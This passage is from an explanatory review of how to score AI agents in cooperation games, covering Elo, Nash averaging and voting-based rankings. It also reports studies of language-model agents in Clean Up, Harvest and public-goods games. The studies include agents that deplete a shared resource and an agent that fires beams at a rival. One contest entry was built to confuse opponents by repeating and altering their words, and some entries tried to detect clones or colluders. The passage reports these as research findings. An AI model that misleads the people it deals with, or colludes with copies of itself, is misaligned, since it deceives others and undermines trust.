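Because the factors multiply, a strong ability can't make up for a weak one. The fitting procedure starts with every value of θⱼ equally likely and finds the values that best explain the entry's scores, allowing for random variation. The table compares the top-scoring entry with one from team 4.

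| Estimate | Top-scoring entry | Entry from team 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Visiting other groups | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Following conventions | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.42 | 0.58 |

In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the model's predicted score is the base chance raised to the seventh power, which is 0.84⁷ ≈ 0.29 for the top entry and 0.81⁷ ≈ 0.23 for the other. If reciprocity is the only demand, the prediction for the top entry falls to about 0.14, while the other stays at 0.23. The difference in reciprocity is well established, with 94% intervals of 0.38–0.45 for the top entry and 0.74–0.91 for the other. The intervals for newcomers overlap.

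High-scoring entries, including several that had learned their behaviour, generally had high base chances. This is the evidence for the suggestion that leading teams gained much of their advantage where cooperation brought little benefit.

The ability labels are less reliable than the overall pattern. "Teaching" and "sanctioning" applied to the same scenarios, so an estimate of teaching ability could equally be one of sanctioning. The model also doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to. Under its rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the winner preferred the objects that stand for defection, and its low estimate for reciprocity may partly reflect that one choice. Tešić and colleagues interpret profiles only for entries where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

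### Duplicate partners and Nash averaging

An average over scenarios weights each one equally, so a type of partner counts for more when the designers include more versions of it. Three of the contest's six public scenarios for the Prisoner's Dilemma used partners that defect permanently after a few defections. In the ten-round tournament with one partner of each kind, adding a second tit-for-tat partner moves tit-for-tat ahead of always-defect, 24.8 to 22.0.

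Elo ratings, which come from chess, have the same weakness. If two players have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the system predicts that player i wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)),

and it adjusts the ratings until each player's predicted wins match its actual wins. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give an example with three agents. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so all three have equal ratings. Adding a copy of C lowers A's average win rate from 50% to 34% and raises B's to 66%. B now has the highest rating, although no agent plays any differently.

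Their alternative, Nash averaging, calculates the weights from the results. For learners and frozen partners, it works like this:

1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each learner and a column for each partner, and rescale each column to run from 0 to 1.
2. Imagine a game in which one player chooses a mix of learners to make the expected score as high as possible, and another chooses a mix of partners to make it as low as possible.
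3. Find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixes that neither player can improve on alone. If there are several, take the one that spreads the weight most evenly.
4. Score each learner by its average with the equilibrium mix of partners.

An exact copy of a partner gives the second player no new option, so the partner and its copy split the original weight. In the example where agents A, B and C play each other, each has a weight of 1/3. After C is copied, A and B keep 1/3 each, C and its copy have 1/6 each, and all the agents still tie.

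*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used the method to choose test opponents for simulated football teams. Only three of the ten candidate teams received any weight, and those three became the fixed opponents.

Dropping the other partners can remove information a tester needs. In the ten-round tournament, Nash averaging gives always-cooperate and tit-for-tat a weight of one half each as partners and gives always-defect no weight. All three learners then score 0.5, so the method can't distinguish tit-for-tat from a learner that any defector can exploit. Without the rescaling in step 1, always-defect would get all the weight, because every learner scores low with it.

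Weights computed from returns can also make a ranking depend on a small, noisy difference, as in the 2024 Harvest results. The learners' average returns give the selfish partner a weight of 0.77, the inequity-averse partner 0.23 and the prosocial partner 0. HSP and the altruistic version of Role Play then tie for first at 0.94, even though Role Play led by more than ten points with the inequity-averse partner. The tie depends on HSP's 1.11-point lead with the selfish partner, and that lead has a standard error of about 0.87 if each average covers 100 episodes.

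Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge several of these drawbacks. The weights depend on which agents are in the table, the tester no longer controls the weights, and the method is adversarial because it looks for the hardest mix. The equilibrium can also jump after a tiny change in the results, as in one of their examples, where an agent's score drops suddenly from 0 to −1.5. Two selfish partners from different training runs are near-duplicates, so a small difference between them could shift much of the weight to one.

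*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also points out that a method that ignores copies gives testers no way to mark some tasks as more important. A tester who expects mostly selfish partners may want them to count for more. The paper instead proposes using a voting rule to combine rankings of the agents by their scores on each task, an approach that *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) also describes. Applied to frozen partners, this would remove the need to put their scores on a common scale, and a tester could give an important partner extra votes. The tester would still choose the weights.

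## Language models in uniform and mixed teams

Most of the learners and partners described so far were hand-written rules or networks trained for one game. A language model can play from a written description, so a tester can put several different models into one game without training any of them. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues did this with eight language models in OpenSocialJax, their hidden-rule version of Clean Up and Harvest.

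### What the models see and remember

Five agents share a map. At every step, each agent sends its model a separate query containing an 11-by-11 window of the map and a list of possible actions. Agents can't talk or see each other's scores, and each agent's prompt states that only the apples it eats itself count.

Each episode has five trials of up to 400 steps, all with the same map and hidden rules. The map resets between trials, but two kinds of memory carry over. The test software records facts, such as which tool pairs worked and what the agent saw others do. The model also keeps its own notes on how to play. It can change one entry per step, and after each trial it rewrites the notes as a short list of lessons and plans. Its parameters never change, so any improvement between trials must come from this memory or from chance.

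Every result comes from three seeds, with one episode per seed in each game. The models' settings also differed. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash played without its reasoning mode because it tended to overthink.

### Five copies of one model

In uniform teams, where one model controls all five agents, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return in both games. The table shows when teams ate their first apple in Clean Up and how much each agent earned in Harvest. The last column is the Harvest return divided by the points per apple, which is roughly the number of apples each agent ate.

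| Model | Clean Up: first apple, trial 1 (step) | Clean Up: first apple, trials 2–5 (step) | Harvest: return | Harvest: points per apple | Harvest: apples eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 157 | 47 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 145 | 74 | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 209 | 179 | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 142 | 94 | 8.9 | 0.66 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 299 | 188 | 8.9 | 0.62 | 14.4 |
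| GLM-5.3-Flash | 237 | 153 | 8.6 | 0.63 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 390 | 257 | 8.4 | 0.61 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 170 | 75 | 8.3 | 0.61 | 13.6 |

In Clean Up, every team got its first apple sooner once it knew some of the tools. But in most teams, fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. The teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also cleaned less in total and earned less.

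Copies of a model can end up behaving very differently. After the second trial of one episode, a GPT-6-Luna agent noted that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river. Another agent in the same team had cleared 49 cells and eaten nothing. Both had the same parameters and instructions, so the difference came from where they started, what happened to them and what they wrote down.

In Harvest, every team emptied the orchard before the end of the trial, even though they were told explicitly in the prompt that a patch eaten bare would never grow back. Claude's teams kept the orchard going the longest and did best in the second trial. From the third trial on, nearly all of Claude's agents concluded that holding back was pointless. One agent, whose rivals were copies of itself, wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

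Restraint explains only part of Claude's lead. Its agents ate about 15% more apples than GPT-6-Sol's and got about 15% more reward from each. The higher reward per apple comes from eating apples at the most rewarding stage of ripeness, which Claude's agents did 72% of the time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's agents had information on just as many of the payoffs but ate apples at that stage only 37% of the time.

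### Five different models in one game

In the mixed arena, Guo and colleagues assigned one agent to each of five models: Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6-Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. They used the same three seeds and rotated the seats. They show the returns in a chart, without exact figures.

In the mixed team playing Clean Up, Claude kept cleaning and did a growing share of it over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. Claude's agent wrote in one episode that "D never cleans", but went on cleaning anyway. Its return was far lower than in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any uniform team except Claude's, so it would look successful if measured only by collective return, which doesn't show the main cleaner's loss.

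Guo and colleagues conclude that one cooperative agent can sustain the public good to its own detriment. Claude did earn less than in a team of five Claudes, but it couldn't choose its partners. Its real alternative was to stop cleaning with the same four partners, which might have earned it even less. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In Clean Up, a single cooperator among defectors earned more than a defector in a team of defectors, because apples grow only if somebody cleans. So Claude may have cleaned partly out of self-interest, although the arena isn't quite the same case because some of the other models also cleaned. Replacing Claude's agent with one that never cleans would show how much Claude lost or gained by cleaning.

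In Harvest, Claude stopped holding back when it played in the mixed team. One of its notes reads: "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." The mixed team emptied the orchard as quickly as the uniform teams of the other four models, and Claude's return fell to their level. Some models that had done worse in uniform teams earned slightly more in the mixed one. Claude still picked apples at their most valuable stage. If it still earned more per apple, it must have eaten fewer, perhaps because others took them while it waited.

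Claude also tried deterrence. Players in this version of Harvest can fire a beam that sends another player back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps. In one episode, Claude noted that hitting the greediest player once or twice "did not stop it".

These findings come from one Claude agent in three episodes of each game. All four of its partners changed at once, so the results can't show which of them made restraint pointless.

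### Scripted partners and a missed last payment

Scripted partners make it easier to find the cause, because the tester can work out the best reply to them. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units. The game has ten rounds, and in every round a player pays nothing, 2 units or 4 units into a common pool. Players keep what they have left if their payments add up to at least 120 units; otherwise, everyone loses everything with probability p. An equal split of the target is 2 units per player per round.

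The study covered five models. When copies of one model filled all six seats, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every game. But Gemini's players kept 20 units on average and Grok's only 5, because Grok's players continued to contribute after the target had been met. Four of the five models contributed when p was 0, even though they had nothing to protect.

Each model then played with five scripted partners of one type. The target is out of reach if the partners always pay 0, and they reach it without the model's help if they always pay 4, so the best reply to either type is to pay nothing. The table shows how much the models paid per game and how much of that they paid after the outcome was settled.

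| Model | Partners give 4: total | Partners give 4: paid too late to matter | Partners give 0: total | Partners give 0: paid too late to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.3 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.4 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 32.9 | 16.2 | 30.7 | 11.1 |

Early payments can be reasonable, since the models didn't know that their partners were following a script. Qwen and Grok made large payments after the outcome was settled, when paying helps nobody. Some of these may be arithmetic errors, because the prompt didn't show the running total.

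The models played the best reply in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, some of which always gave 2 or copied the group. In all 186, the best reply was the equal split, which is roughly what most of the models paid anyway. The prompt for these games never told the models to maximise their own payoff, so paying too much early on isn't necessarily a mistake. In uniform teams with p at 0, adding that goal cut Claude Haiku's payments from 18.0 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4.

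Teams of six Gemini copies always reached the target, but teams with one copy replaced by Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at 118, short of the target.

If p is 0.9, skipping that payment reduces Qwen's payoff from a certain 20 units to an average of 2.2, because it has only a 10% chance of keeping its 22 units. But its partners now average only 2.0 each, so a tester who compared Qwen only with them would rank it first.

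Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents tend to copy models that earn more. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen did best. With 30 agents mixing at random, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk, and this switch from Qwen to Gemini appeared with as few as seven or eight agents. In the single-group population at p = 0.9, teams reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the models had been chosen at random. Removing one of the candidate models could also change the winner, as in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments.

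### Rankings that depend on the other entrants

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoopEval* that an agent's performance in games like these can be measured only relative to a population, and their scores reflect this. They had six language models play every match-up in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and told each model to maximise its own points.

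In the plain one-shot games, all the models but the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation pay:

- repeating the game with the same partner;
- changing partners every round but showing each player's record;
- letting players hand their decision to a mediator;
- letting players sign contracts with payments attached.

They calculated the average payoff twice, first with equal shares of all six models and then after 1,000 steps in which models with higher payoffs took over more of the population. On their scale, 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates.

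| Arrangement | Equal shares | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner, repeated | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their records | 0.32 | not calculated |
| New partners, with longer chains of records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Changing partners removed much of the cooperation that repetition had produced, even though players could look up how a new partner had behaved. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record.

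The models' ranking also changed as the population adapted. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B ranked second when all six models had equal shares of the population, but second to last after adaptation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could be too generous under contracts, did better once the models that sometimes took advantage of it became rarer. Each match-up ran only three times, so the averages over many games are more reliable than any single result.

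The Concordia contest, which Smith and colleagues ran in 2024, shows a similar change with real opponents. The 25 teams all wrote code around the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B. Their agents played text-based scenarios such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and forming an alliance between villages. In the evaluation phase, the agents met background players that the teams had not seen. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline agent.

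The top five and the baseline then played each other. MegaMind, an entry that chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, had come first with the background players. Against the other finalists it had the lowest Elo rating, below even the baseline, which had come 16th in the first phase. Three voting methods ranked it fourth of six. The entry ranked fourth by Elo came first under all three voting methods. It looked for common ground with the other agents while considering its own expected profit.

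Some entrants tried to recognise copies of their own agent, much as the winner of the 2023 Melting Pot contest had done, but they gained little from it. One entry with a clone detector finished 20th of 26, and another that looked for possible colluders finished 23rd.

### What frozen partners cannot test

An agent's behaviour can change while its parameters stay fixed. The models in OpenSocialJax play differently because their notes change, and smaller networks can do something similar. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a wide range of co-players and let them use their history from the current episode. The agents learned to find a good response to a new co-player during the episode, without further training.

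Most frozen partners keep no memory between episodes. Some react within an episode, but a learner can't teach them, deter them or win them over from one episode to the next. Tests with these partners therefore give a learner little credit for being good at influencing others.

For example, suppose a learner plays five ten-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner, using the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments. The first partner always defects. The second has a memory. It defects throughout the first match, cooperates throughout the second, and then sticks with whichever earned it more. These are the learner's total scores:

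| Learner | Partner that always defects | Partner with a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 0 | 30 |
| Always-defect | 50 | 90 |
| Tit-for-tat | 45 | 129 |

Always-defect does best with the first partner, and tit-for-tat does best with the second, which has a memory. The second partner earns 14 by defecting against tit-for-tat and 30 by cooperating, so it keeps cooperating with tit-for-tat, but it has no reason to cooperate with always-defect.

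*SODE* (2026) tests how partners influence language models, using fixed strategies from earlier experiments on people. A generous strategy is meant to keep cooperation going, while an extortionate one gives its partner a reason to cooperate but takes the larger share. The test measures how much more a model cooperates with the generous strategy, and how much less it cooperates after being exploited. These measures show how well a model responds to pressure, but not whether it can change a partner's behaviour.

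The main objection to adapting partners is that each learner can change the partner the next one meets, which makes tests harder to repeat and compare. Resetting the partner's memory before each test prevents this, and the partner in the example is as repeatable as any frozen one. Language models are harder to control. Small early differences can grow, as they did between the two GPT-6-Luna agents, so three episodes are too few for precise comparisons. Providers can also change or withdraw closed models, making it impossible to repeat the test with the same partner.

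It is also harder to tell why a learner did well. When all five agents adapt at once, a high score may reflect good play, luck with partners or successful manipulation. A learner can raise its score by teaching its partners or by misleading them. One Concordia entry was designed to confuse its opponents by repeating and altering what they had said.

These are good reasons to keep frozen partners as a baseline, but they don't make up for what such partners leave out. OpenSocialJax stores facts about tools and apples separately from a model's notes and its record of other players. A tester could run the same partner twice, once with its full memory and once with everything about other players deleted between trials. The partner would know the game equally well in both runs, so a difference in the learner's return, averaged over enough episodes, would measure how much the learner gained or lost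 because its partner remembered it.
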